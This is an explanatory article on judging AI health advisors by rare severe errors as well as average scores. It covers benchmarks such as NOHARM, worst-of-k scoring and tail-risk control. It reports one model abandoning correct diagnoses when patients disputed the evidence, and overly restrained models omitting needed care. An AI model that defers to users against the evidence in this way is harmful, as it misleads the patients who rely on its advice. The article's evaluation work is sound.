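# Weighing average benefit against rare severe harms when approving AI advisors

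## What does approving an AI advisor involve, and how can an average mislead?

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives advice a person may act on. For example, a layperson might ask a chatbot about a rash, or a family doctor might enter a puzzling case into a clinical search tool. Somebody has to decide whether such a system is good enough to release, usually based on an average, such as the share of test questions it got right or the mean grade experts gave its answers. An advisor with an excellent average can still, once in several thousand conversations, give advice that kills or disables the person who follows it, so whoever approves it has to weigh many modest benefits against a few severe harms.

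### Who decides

Depending on the product, the decision belongs to a regulator, to a hospital or other buyer, or to the developer alone.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, and its authority over software depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. That depends largely on the maker's intended use. Software that supports clinicians' decisions falls outside the device rules only if clinicians can independently review and understand its recommendations, according to the law firm AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its oversight by rewriting two guidance documents, without public input, to cover fewer products, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*. One change eases enforcement for certain software that gives a clinician a single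 diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The rules for chatbots used by the public are less clear. The revised policy on "general wellness" products does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which composes new answers rather than selecting prewritten ones. The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*.

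A hospital that buys an AI advisor for its doctors makes its own decision about the tool, whether or not a regulator has already made one. Hospitals and doctors are not confident that they can make this decision well. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing them are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety of these tools, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

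The developer of a consumer chatbot may decide alone whether to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI launched a feature that lets users link their medical records to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians tested the feature extensively before release, but that ChatGPT can still make mistakes. The day before the launch, a former pastor named Scott Winters sued the company and asked a California court to halt the feature until independent auditors could verify its safety, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI had marketed the January version of the product as neither a diagnostic nor a symptom-screening tool. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, treats this as a plausible attempt to stay outside the legal definition of a device, and argues that a maker's own statement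 of intended use is not enough to do so.

Approving an AI advisor means judging something less well defined than a drug, because a drug has a stated use and people ask a chatbot whatever they like. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) argues that the FDA's disease-by-disease approach could lead the agency to demand performance data for every potential disease, and calls this neither feasible nor necessary. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying the data are unnecessary, but it is hard to dispute that collecting all of them is infeasible. Any approval therefore rests on a sample of the questions users will ask. The product also changes faster than the evidence about it. Winters's complaint concerns answers from GPT-4o, but the feature he wants halted launched on two later models.

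### Severe harm, and harm compared with what

Severe harm means death, lasting injury or a comparably serious loss, such as losing a home through bad legal advice. Researchers need a more precise definition. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, a standard set of 100 test cases modelled on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale that combines a judgement of appropriateness with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was. The benchmark measures potential harm, because no patient followed the advice.

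The harm tail is the small share of cases in which the outcome or the advice is worst. For an advisor that has handled 10,000 consultations, it might be the worst ten.

Advice can do damage through errors of commission, which recommend something harmful, or errors of omission, which leave out something needed. Wu and colleagues give the example of a simple urinary tract infection. Prescribing opioids for the pain would be an error of commission. Failing to prescribe the antibiotic, or to say which symptoms mean the patient should return, would be an error of omission. Omissions are easy to miss because nothing in the written advice looks wrong, yet they made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the benchmark.

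Winters's complaint alleges errors of both kinds. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, ChatGPT's replies described his dizziness and swings in blood pressure as "not something dangerous" and told him to stay in his recliner. By his account, he put off treatment for about six weeks and then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks blood flow in the lungs. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT erred by omission in not telling him to see a doctor, and by commission in advising him to sit still, since immobility is a known risk factor for clots.

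The last basic term is the comparator, which is what the advisor is judged against: a typical clinician, an expert panel, another product, or no advice at all. The choice of comparator can reverse the verdict. In the NOHARM benchmark, where specialists set the standard, the worst of the main models gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical "Do Nothing" plan, which recommends no action, and it carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model they evaluated did better than that, so a model that looks unacceptable against specialists can still look better than no advice. The gap between the models and doing nothing is probably wider here than it would be for everyday questions, because these cases had already puzzled a doctor enough to consult a specialist.

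### Two advisors

Suppose experts grade two advisors from 0 to 100 on the same 10,000 consultations. Advisor A scores 90 in 9,990 of them and 0 in the other 10, where its advice is dangerous. Advisor B scores 88 every time.

Mean of A = (9,990 × 90 + 10 × 0) ÷ 10,000 = 89.91

Mean of B = 88

A's average score is almost two points higher than B's, and its ten failures lowered that average by 0.09 of a point. If both were released and each handled a million consultations a day, A's failure rate of one in a thousand would produce about 1,000 complete failures a day, and B would produce none.

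A could fail completely in 222 of the 10,000 cases and its mean, 88.002, would still be higher than B's. A developer trying to raise the mean also has little reason to fix the failures. Eliminating all ten would raise A's mean to 90.00, while improving the routine answers from 90 to 90.1 and leaving the failures alone would raise it to 90.01.

A could still be the better product. It gives slightly better advice to 999 people in every 1,000, and if those two points stand for real gains in health, they add up to 19,980 points over the 9,990 ordinary cases, against 880 lost in the ten bad ones. But each failure loses 88 points and each ordinary case gains 2, so comparing these totals means treating one complete failure as 44 times as bad as one small improvement is good. If the failures are deaths and the improvements are clearer wording, hardly anyone would accept that ratio. For A and B to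 tie, each failure would have to score −1,910, which is impossible on a scale that stops at zero. How heavily to weigh a failure is a question of values, and anyone who ranks advisors by their mean score has already answered it, usually without noticing.

### Why the problem is hard

The example assumes that the approver knows about the ten failures. In practice the approver often won't, because an advisor has far more users than any test of it has cases. OpenAI counts more than 300 million people a week who bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. That count includes people who want a healthier routine as well as people with chest pain, so only some of them are making decisions that could lead to a death.

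Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. An error of omission can do great harm in that last group, because a falsely reassured person may never see anyone who would catch the mistake.

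The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output for each query. At a million queries a day, it would produce about one harmful output a day. The table repeats this calculation for other rates. Its last column assumes that each of 300 million weekly users asks one question.

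| Rate of complete failure | Expected in a test of 10,000 cases | Expected per day at 1 million a day | Expected per week at 300 million a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 300 |

In the lower two rows, a test of 10,000 cases, which is large for expert grading, will most likely contain no failures. Even advisor A, with its high failure rate of one in a thousand, could easily pass a smaller test without a failure. The chance that 100 randomly chosen cases include none of its failures is 0.999^100, or about 90%. For 1,000 cases it is still about 37%. An examiner whose sample contained no failures would report a mean of exactly 90 and no dangerous answers. Wu and colleagues raise the same objection to the common practice of having experts review a sample of answers. The experts can judge the harm in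 the cases they see, but they have no systematic way to find rare severe failures in the cases they don't.

Chance also matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues repeatedly gave five models the same requests, and some requests produced a harmful output only after thousands of attempts. The models should have refused these requests, which sought help with wrongdoing, so the rates are weak evidence about medical advice. But rare harmful answers can arise the same way on other topics, and a test that asks each question once will tend to miss them.

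Refusing or delaying approval of an unproven advisor also hurts people, and how much depends on what they would do without it. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a West Health and Gallup survey of Americans who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days. When asked why, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they were unable to. For many of them, the realistic comparison may be between the advisor and no advice. More than half of users consult AI before or after seeing a doctor, and for them the comparison is with the doctor alone, which is a much higher standard. A single release decision covers both groups because they use the same product.

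OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT's answer warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. The mother went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. OpenAI chose this story to support its case, just as Winters's lawyers chose his, and neither story shows how often such outcomes occur. A rule that kept chatbots away from health questions might have protected Winters but left the mother without her sight. Harm from missing advice is harder to see because nobody sues over advice they never received. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that sell such tools, but the harm it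 describes is real and should be counted.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Unlike law and personal finance, medicine has shared definitions for grading harm by severity. Its regulators have also spent decades evaluating products that help most patients and badly injure a few. The same reasoning applies in other fields. Advisor A's mean would still be 89.91 if it gave tax advice and its ten failures were bankruptcies.

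## Which measures show rare severe errors?

Advisor A's ten failures lower its mean by less than a tenth of a point, so an approver needs a different measure to detect them. Researchers use several, and two of these measures can easily rank the same pair of advisors in opposite orders.

### Counting severe errors

The simplest measure is the severe-error rate:

severe-error rate = cases with at least one severe error ÷ all cases

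For advisor A this is 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1%, and for advisor B it is zero. The number needed to harm is 1 divided by that rate, so A commits one severe error per 1,000 cases on average. (Drug trials usually calculate it from the difference between the treated group and the comparison group, which gives a larger number if the comparison group also suffers harm.)

The number needed to harm is easy to picture, but comparing two of them can mislead. Doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 prevents 500 severe errors per million cases, while doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 prevents five. A test with no severe errors gives an infinite number needed to harm, even if it had only 50 cases.

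Neither figure shows how bad each severe error was, so ten deaths and ten lost fingers give the same rate. Both figures also leave out any good the advisor did in the other 9,990 cases.

The rate of unsafe answers depends on the cutoff graders use for "safe". PatientSafetyBench, a test of advice to patients, originally used an average harmfulness score from 1 to 5. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, instead reported the share of answers that scored 1 or 2, which they counted as safe. This share is easier to interpret, but it treats an answer that scores 3 the same as one that scores 5.

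Whether a measure shows rare severe errors also depends on the grader's accuracy. Shi and colleagues used an AI model to label answers safe or unsafe, and its labels matched those of clinicians on 88.8% of a sample. A grader that differs from clinicians on one answer in nine can't measure a failure rate of one in a thousand, because its mistakes would far outnumber the real failures. Human graders would not fully solve this, because physicians also disagree. In the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that their automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

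### Weighting errors by severity

A severity-weighted mean keeps the benefits in the calculation and makes the serious cases count for more. If each case has a score s and a weight w,

severity-weighted mean = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Someone has to choose the weights. For *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a committee of seven senior clinicians, three medical informatics experts and two language-model specialists agreed on weights from 1 to 5 for the benchmark's 30 criteria after three rounds of consultation. Emergency care for a heart attack, for example, counts three to five times as much as a general health question.

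Wu and colleagues classed errors as mild, moderate or severe, following the World Health Organization's definitions. These classes rank harms but don't specify how many mild harms equal a severe one, so Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and looked for a region where small changes barely altered the ranking of models. They chose 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. This is a sensible way to get a stable leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

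The choice can decide which advisor wins. Suppose each of A's ten failed cases carries extra weight and every other case has a weight of 1. Borrowing the top weight from each benchmark gives:

A, with failures weighted 5 = (9,990 × 90 + 50 × 0) ÷ (9,990 + 50) = 89.55

A, with failures weighted 24 = (9,990 × 90 + 240 × 0) ÷ (9,990 + 240) = 87.89

B scores 88 under both weightings, so A ranks above B under the first and below it under the second. The ranking reverses at a weight of about 23.

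That calculation puts the heavy weight only on the cases A got wrong. Wang and colleagues weight each case by its type, whether or not the model handles it well, and this can hide rare failures again. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 consultations are emergencies, and A handles 990 of them well. If every emergency has a weight of 5, A's weighted mean is 89.68. Raising the weight further never brings it below 89.1, A's mean over the emergencies alone, so A scores higher than B at any weight.

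*WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, penalizes errors according to their severity. An answer loses 5 points for failing one safety criterion and 1 for a formatting fault, so a dangerous answer can't score well just by being neatly laid out. A single dangerous answer would still have little effect on an average over thousands of answers.

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) proposed the Risk-Sensitive Hallucination Score, which a computer can calculate from the text alone. The score is based on a search for six kinds of risky phrases: treatment instructions, warnings against a treatment, doses, cues about urgency, names of high-risk drugs, and overconfident claims. Doshi set the weight of each phrase by hand.

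score = total weight of the phrases found ÷ (1 + log(1 + length of the answer))

The division keeps long answers from scoring high merely because they are long.

The score measures only risky wording, and Doshi acknowledges that it does not assess medical correctness or patient outcomes. Doshi tested it on three small models from one family, using 200 invented patient questions. Cues about urgency, such as advice to go to the emergency room, appeared in 33.5% of the largest model's answers and 0.5% of the smallest's, and they raise the largest model's risk score. But one of the sample questions comes from a patient with hours of chest tightness and shortness of breath who asks whether to wait it out at home, and that patient should get an urgent answer. The score also misses omitted advice, because there is no phrase to detect. It might help to pick out answers for an expert to read, but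 it can't serve as a harm rate.

### The worst share of cases

Another approach is to look only at the lowest scores. For n cases and a chosen share q, let m = q × n, and number the scores from the lowest up.

lowest quantile = sₘ, the score at position m

tail average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) ÷ m

Banks apply the same two measures to financial losses and call them value at risk and conditional value at risk. The table gives both measures for the two advisors.

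| Share of cases (q) | A's lowest quantile | A's tail average | B, on both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 89.1 | 88 |
| 1% | 90 | 81 | 88 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 88 |

The 1% quantile is the 100th-lowest score, so it doesn't show how bad the scores below it are. For A, it is a good score of 90, even though ten scores are zero. For this reason, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prefer the tail average in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*.

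The tail average does include the ten zeros, but how much they matter depends on q. Over the worst 10% of cases, 990 good answers dilute the ten failures and A still beats B. The two advisors tie at 4.5%, and over the worst 1%, A loses by seven points. A developer who had already seen the results could truthfully report the worst 5%, where A leads by 88.2 to 88, and a competitor could just as truthfully report the worst 4%, where B leads by 88 to 87.75.

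Which share to use is a value judgement that statistics can't settle, and the approver has to make it before anyone sees the scores. At 10%, the average includes ordinary mediocre answers as well as disastrous ones, while at 0.1% it covers only the ten people worst served. A small share also leaves few cases to average, since the worst 1% of a 100-case benchmark is a single case.

Faults in the scoring scale affect the tail average as well as the mean. If a useless answer and a fatal one both score 0, the tail average is the same whichever one the advisor gives.

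### Unlucky patients and unlucky answers

A's ten failures could have two different causes. A may always fail the same ten patients, for example by recommending a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. Or any patient may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a terrible answer, and would probably get a good one by asking again. Testing each question once gives roughly the same mean, severe-error rate and tail average in both cases.

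If the failures recur with particular patients, the developer can look for what those patients have in common, then fix the fault or stop using the advisor for such cases. If the failures are random, there may be no such group, but generating several answers and comparing them could help.

To tell the two apart, a tester has to ask the same question repeatedly. The worst-of-k score is the expected lowest score among k answers to one question, averaged over all the questions. Suppose the tester collects n answers and numbers their scores from the lowest up. Then

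worst-of-k = the sum over i of sᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that sᵢ is the lowest score among k answers drawn at random. If nine answers to a question score 90 and one scores 0, the result is 81 for k = 1, 45 for k = 5 and 0 for k = 10.

If A always fails the same ten patients, its worst-of-k score stays at 89.91 however large k is, because repetition never exposes this kind of failure. If A's failures occur by chance, the score falls slowly as k grows. At k = 16 it is 90 × 0.999¹⁶, or 88.6, which is still better than B's 88. B scores higher only once k reaches 23. The choice of k can therefore determine which advisor scores higher, as can the choice of cut-off for a tail average.

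Real advisors probably have both problems. Wu and colleagues presented each NOHARM case in its original form and in ten variants that should not have changed the advice. Differences between cases accounted for 50% to 85% of the variation in results, and differences between versions of the same case accounted for the rest. The patient's problem mattered more than its description, but the description still had a considerable effect. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) argues that any benchmark of clinical actions must rerun the same case.

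OpenAI brought the worst-of-k score to wide attention with HealthBench, a benchmark it released in May 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic health conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The tested model answers the user's last message. GPT-4.1 checks the answer against criteria that doctors wrote for that conversation, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum possible, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

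HealthBench's headline result is a mean score, which was 0.60 for OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI also asked each question 16 times and plotted how the worst score fell as the number of answers grew. TechRound reported that the worst of the 16 could be a third below the average, which would be about 0.40 for a model with a mean of 0.60. A drop of this size shows that answers vary a lot, but not that the worst ones are dangerous. HealthBench also grades communication and completeness, so an answer can lose points for being vague or hard to follow.

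Wang and colleagues found steeper drops when they collected ten answers to each of 60 cases. The worst-of-10 scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 were about two-thirds lower than their single-answer scores. The score of MedGPT, the best performer, fell by about a third. Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, employs several of the researchers, and the automatic grader was DeepSeek-R1, which was also one of the models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.10 out of 1 on diagnosing common conditions, which is low enough to suggest a fault in the set-up. All of these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but they show that a model's worst-of-10 score can be far below its single-answer score.

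Later health benchmarks have mostly gone back to averages. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports results on five of them. Two use mean scores, two use the share of runs that pass every check, and one uses the share of cases graded perfect. Two of the five grade each case only once, so they can't detect variation between a model's answers to the same case. CHI-Bench, another of the five, averages the results of three attempts at each case. A model that completes every case in one of its three attempts therefore gets the same score as a model that always completes a third of the cases and never completes the rest.

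Some researchers adjust average scores for the length of answers rather than for the severity of errors. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a formula that subtracts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. On HealthBench's hardest questions, this adjustment changed KMed-31B's rank against both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

A developer's system card, the document that describes how it tested a model, can be more informative. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives both mean HealthBench scores and a separate error rate for urgent situations. The o3 model had a higher mean score than gpt-5-main (59.8% against 54.3%) but made errors in more of the urgent cases (3.4% against 1.8%). Among the other five models on the card's chart, a higher mean always went with fewer urgent errors. The mean showed large differences in safety fairly well but small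 ones poorly.

### Guarantees on the tail average

All of these figures describe a sample of past answers. Some statisticians have tried to go further and guarantee that the tail average of future answers will stay within a limit. Chen and colleagues do this by adding a filter to an existing model, without retraining it. Their method measures harm, so higher numbers are worse and the tail is the highest share of harm ratings. It works as follows:

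1. Draw a random sample of the questions users ask, and have the model write several answers to each.
2. Have people rate the harm in every answer, and have a cheap automatic scorer rate it too.
3. Pick a cut-off for the automatic score and discard every answer above it. For each question, record the worst human rating among the answers that remain.
4. Calculate the tail average of those worst ratings over all questions, and add a margin for sampling error. For 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 standard errors.
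5. Repeat for other cut-offs, starting with the strictest, and keep the loosest one reached before the total exceeds the chosen limit.

After release, the system generates answers until one passes the filter, or declines to answer. With a large enough sample, there is a 95% chance that the chosen cut-off keeps the true tail average within the limit. This holds even if the automatic scorer is bad, though a bad scorer makes the system discard more answers, which costs money.

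Chen and colleagues tested the method on toxic language, using 10,000 prompts and the model Llama 2 7B. They set the cut-off on 60% of the prompts and checked it on the rest, where the tail average stayed within the limit. An existing toxicity model replaced the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it served as the automatic scorer.

The method has several gaps when used to approve medical advisors. The smallest tail tested was the worst 10%, and at that cut-off advisor A looks better than B. The method also counts a refusal as zero harm, which is reasonable for toxic language, but refusing to answer someone with chest pain may be a severe error. The guarantee covers only questions like those in the sample, so it could fail if new users brought different problems. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which controls the tail average in a related way, has a similar restriction.

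Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) removed the last of these restrictions in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*. Their newer method adjusts the cut-off after every answer, tightening it when recent harm is high and loosening it when harm is low. The tail average over the whole run approaches the limit or falls below it, even if the questions change over time. The possible overshoot shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of answers so far.

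This method is slow for very rare harms. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the proof guarantees an overshoot below 0.1 after roughly 100,000 answers if the tail is the worst 10%, but only after about 6 trillion if it is the worst 0.1%. These are worst-case bounds, and the method may do much better in practice. But each new cut-off depends on how harmful the previous answer was, and the harm from a missed blood clot may take weeks to appear.

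## Do benchmark averages hide the most dangerous errors?

Several medical studies have graded the same models on both average score and dangerous errors. Models with much higher averages usually make fewer dangerous errors, but the correlation is too weak to show which of two advisors with similar averages is safer. An approver therefore can't rely on average scores alone to judge the risk of severe harm.

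Models consistently score close to 100% on the multiple-choice tests that researchers used to rely on, so those tests are no longer useful for tracking progress, said Peter Brodeur, a clinical fellow at Harvard, according to Fortune (2026). An approver choosing between two models with similar scores needs to know how bad their few wrong answers are.

### How NOHARM grades advice

Wu and colleagues drew the cases for their NOHARM benchmark from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. Three physicians sampled a database of 4,356 such consultations and picked 149 candidates. After specialists reviewed these, the researchers kept 100, ten from each of ten specialties. They altered ages, lab values and other incidental details so that nobody could identify a patient.

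Eight language models then wrote good and bad recommendations for every case, 17,278 in all. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, about 42 per case, which physicians rated. A system taking the test writes a plan in its own words without seeing this list, and an AI grader checks which listed actions the plan contains. A severe error means leaving out an action that all three physicians rated 9 on the nine-point scale, or including one that all three rated 1.

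In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy. Her next dose was two weeks away and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors in its plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, protective drugs beforehand and vital-sign checks every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer, but a busy doctor could easily think it was careful.

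The study has changed considerably since its first version in December 2025. The table compares the two versions, with the number needed to harm in brackets.

| | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 31 | 24 |
| Cases with potential for severe harm, safest system | 8.7% (11.5) | 2.9% (34) |
| Cases with potential for severe harm, least safe system | 22.2% (4.5) | 24.6% (4.1) |
| Cases with potential for severe harm, taking no action | 28.6% (3.5) | 37% (2.7) |
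| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 76.6% | more than 80% |

The safest system's rate fell by two-thirds. Better models probably explain part of the drop, and several specialist tools that search medical references before answering did better than the leading general-purpose models. But the rate scored for taking no action rose from 29% to 37%, even though doing nothing can't get worse with time. The scoring must have changed as well, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure progress alone.

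Every model beat inaction on these rates in both versions, but the worst models in the 2025 version made more severe errors in total, about 40 over the 100 cases compared with 29 for the no-action plan. The models' errors affected fewer cases because several occurred in the same case. Whether the worst models did better than no action therefore depends on whether two severe errors in one patient's plan count once or twice.

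Wu and colleagues warn that these rates of potential harm apply to a selected set of cases and aren't estimates of how often patients come to harm. A doctor might order a test that the AI failed to recommend, or the patient might recover without it.

### How well other scores predict safety

The December 2025 version also compared each model's safety with its results on other benchmarks. The safety score combined mild, moderate and severe errors, weighted by severity. It had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks models by public votes on their answers. Squaring these figures shows that each benchmark accounted for about 40% of the variation in safety between models. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, had no statistically significant correlation with safety. A model's age, size and use of step-by-step reasoning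 also did not predict how safe it was.

A correlation of 0.61 to 0.64 is useful but weak. If both scores follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen models is the safer one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is lower when the two models' scores are close, as they usually are for the products an approver is seriously considering.

The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger than this, because a test of 100 cases measures safety imprecisely, which weakens the observed correlation. But the safety score is itself an average, so it could miss a difference in severe errors alone. Wu and colleagues left the analysis out of the 2026 version, so the figures describe only models from 2025 and earlier.

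The 2025 results also suggest that a cautious style doesn't guarantee safety. Wu and colleagues measured each model's restraint, meaning how well it avoided recommending care of doubtful value. The most restrained model, o3 mini, was also the least complete, recommending all the clearly needed actions in only 28% of cases. Safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint. A model that recommends very little makes few errors of commission, but it leaves out more of the care that patients need.

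High scores can also come from memorization. Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. When they deliberately trained a small model on the public cases, it scored almost perfectly on those but clearly worse on the private ones. None of the products they evaluated showed this pattern, but an approver who sees only a score on public questions can't rule out memorization.

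### Doctors working with a model

When the user is a doctor, a model's errors matter only if the doctor fails to correct them. In the 2025 version, ten internists answered 30 of the cases without AI. On the safety score, the best model was 9.7 points above the internists, and the weakest models were 19.2 points below them.

For the 2026 version, Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and internet search, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including commercial AI products. The order varied between physicians. The researchers graded the 606 plans the same way as the models' answers.

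Access to AI improved the plans on average, but many physicians barely used it. In the 222 cases where a physician messaged GPT-5.4 at all, they sent an average of 1.8 messages. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested to them. If they had added all of its suggestions to their plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did, so the physicians and the model were missing different things.

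This is good evidence that the two can complement each other, but weaker evidence about rare severe harm, because the study's main measure was a severity-weighted average. A physician could raise that average by fixing many moderate errors while leaving a severe one in place.

### When accuracy rises, do dangerous errors fall?

Comparing different models can't show what happens to safety when a developer makes one product more accurate. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* that safety and accuracy often diverge. They gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, in a framework they call SaFE-Scale. A radiologist had marked wrong options as high-risk if acting on them could plausibly lead to significant harm, delay or serious mismanagement, which is a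 lower bar than severe harm.

The first three columns of the table give their results, averaged over the models. The last column gives high-risk errors as a share of all wrong answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |
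| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| Clinicians' notes plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Clinicians' notes | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |

The clinicians' notes helped by far the most, making all 34 models more accurate and safer. No real product could match this condition, because the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the notes. The other ways of supplying information raised accuracy by less than five points and cut high-risk errors by less than two and a half.

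The last column supports a milder conclusion than Wind and colleagues' claim that safety did not track accuracy. High-risk errors made up between 40% and 47% of wrong answers under every condition, so they fell roughly in proportion to errors in general. As with the mean scores in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, accuracy was a good guide only to large differences in safety. Moving from a single search to a multi-step search raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but high-risk errors also rose by 0.7 of a point. That increase is only about one and a half questions out of 200 for a typical model, so it's weak evidence that multi-step search is dangerous, but it does show that a two-point gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain in safety.

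When accuracy is already high, a small drop can matter a great deal. Adding a distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, but high-risk errors rose by about a third.

The dangerous errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When the models had only the question, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. All 34 models got one question wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk answer. Those 15 questions made up 7.5% of the benchmark but accounted for about 46% of its high-risk errors. A benchmark without them would have made every model look much safer.

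Most of these errors recur with particular patients, so repeating the question can't fix them. Wind and colleagues had eight models answer each question several times, usually 20, and took the most common answer. This reduced high-risk errors by half a point at most. Inconsistent answers were also a weak warning sign. On a scale where 100% means the same answer every time, the models averaged 95% on questions they got right and 88% on their high-risk errors.

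Asking several models helped less than one might hope. Wind and colleagues tested four panels of three models that decided by majority vote, and on average the panels did no better than their best member. When given only the question, all three members gave the same wrong answer about 6% of the time. Wu and colleagues got better results by having one model review another's plan, particularly when the models came from different companies, but the gain depended on a strong final reviewer.

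The radiology study can't measure omissions, because its multiple-choice questions already list the right answer. If most severe errors in free-text advice are omissions, as NOHARM suggests, the study misses the most common kind. Wind and colleagues also tested only models they could run themselves, some of them very small, so the absolute error rates are weak evidence of how often leading commercial products make mistakes.

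### Tidy questions and untidy patients

Benchmark questions usually state the facts clearly and in order, while patients ramble, leave things out and contradict themselves. For this reason, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models on two versions of 240 cases in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. The first version of each case was clean, and the second added a complication, such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or a patient who disputes the test results.

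Five of the seven models got 39 out of 40 cases right when recognizing clinical priorities in clean text. In a separate task with irrelevant detail added, the models' scores for extracting the important information ranged from 0.64 to 4.98, a 7.8-fold spread.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the noise. The two results come from different tasks, and the extraction score rewards short answers, so a wordy model can score badly without missing anything. The models also differed before anyone added noise, but accuracy on the easier task concealed the gap. On the clean text, GPT-5 scored about 5.1, while a compressed version of Qwen3, one of the five models with near-perfect accuracy, scored 2.67.

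The results for contradictory patients are easier to interpret. GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its correct judgements when the patient's account conflicted with the evidence, while DeepSeek abandoned 6%. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, the patient firmly denied drinking, and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. Extra medical training made one small model worse, raising the share of correct judgements it abandoned from 27% to half. These percentages come from at most 40 cases per model, and Shen and colleagues did not grade how harmful the reversals would have been.

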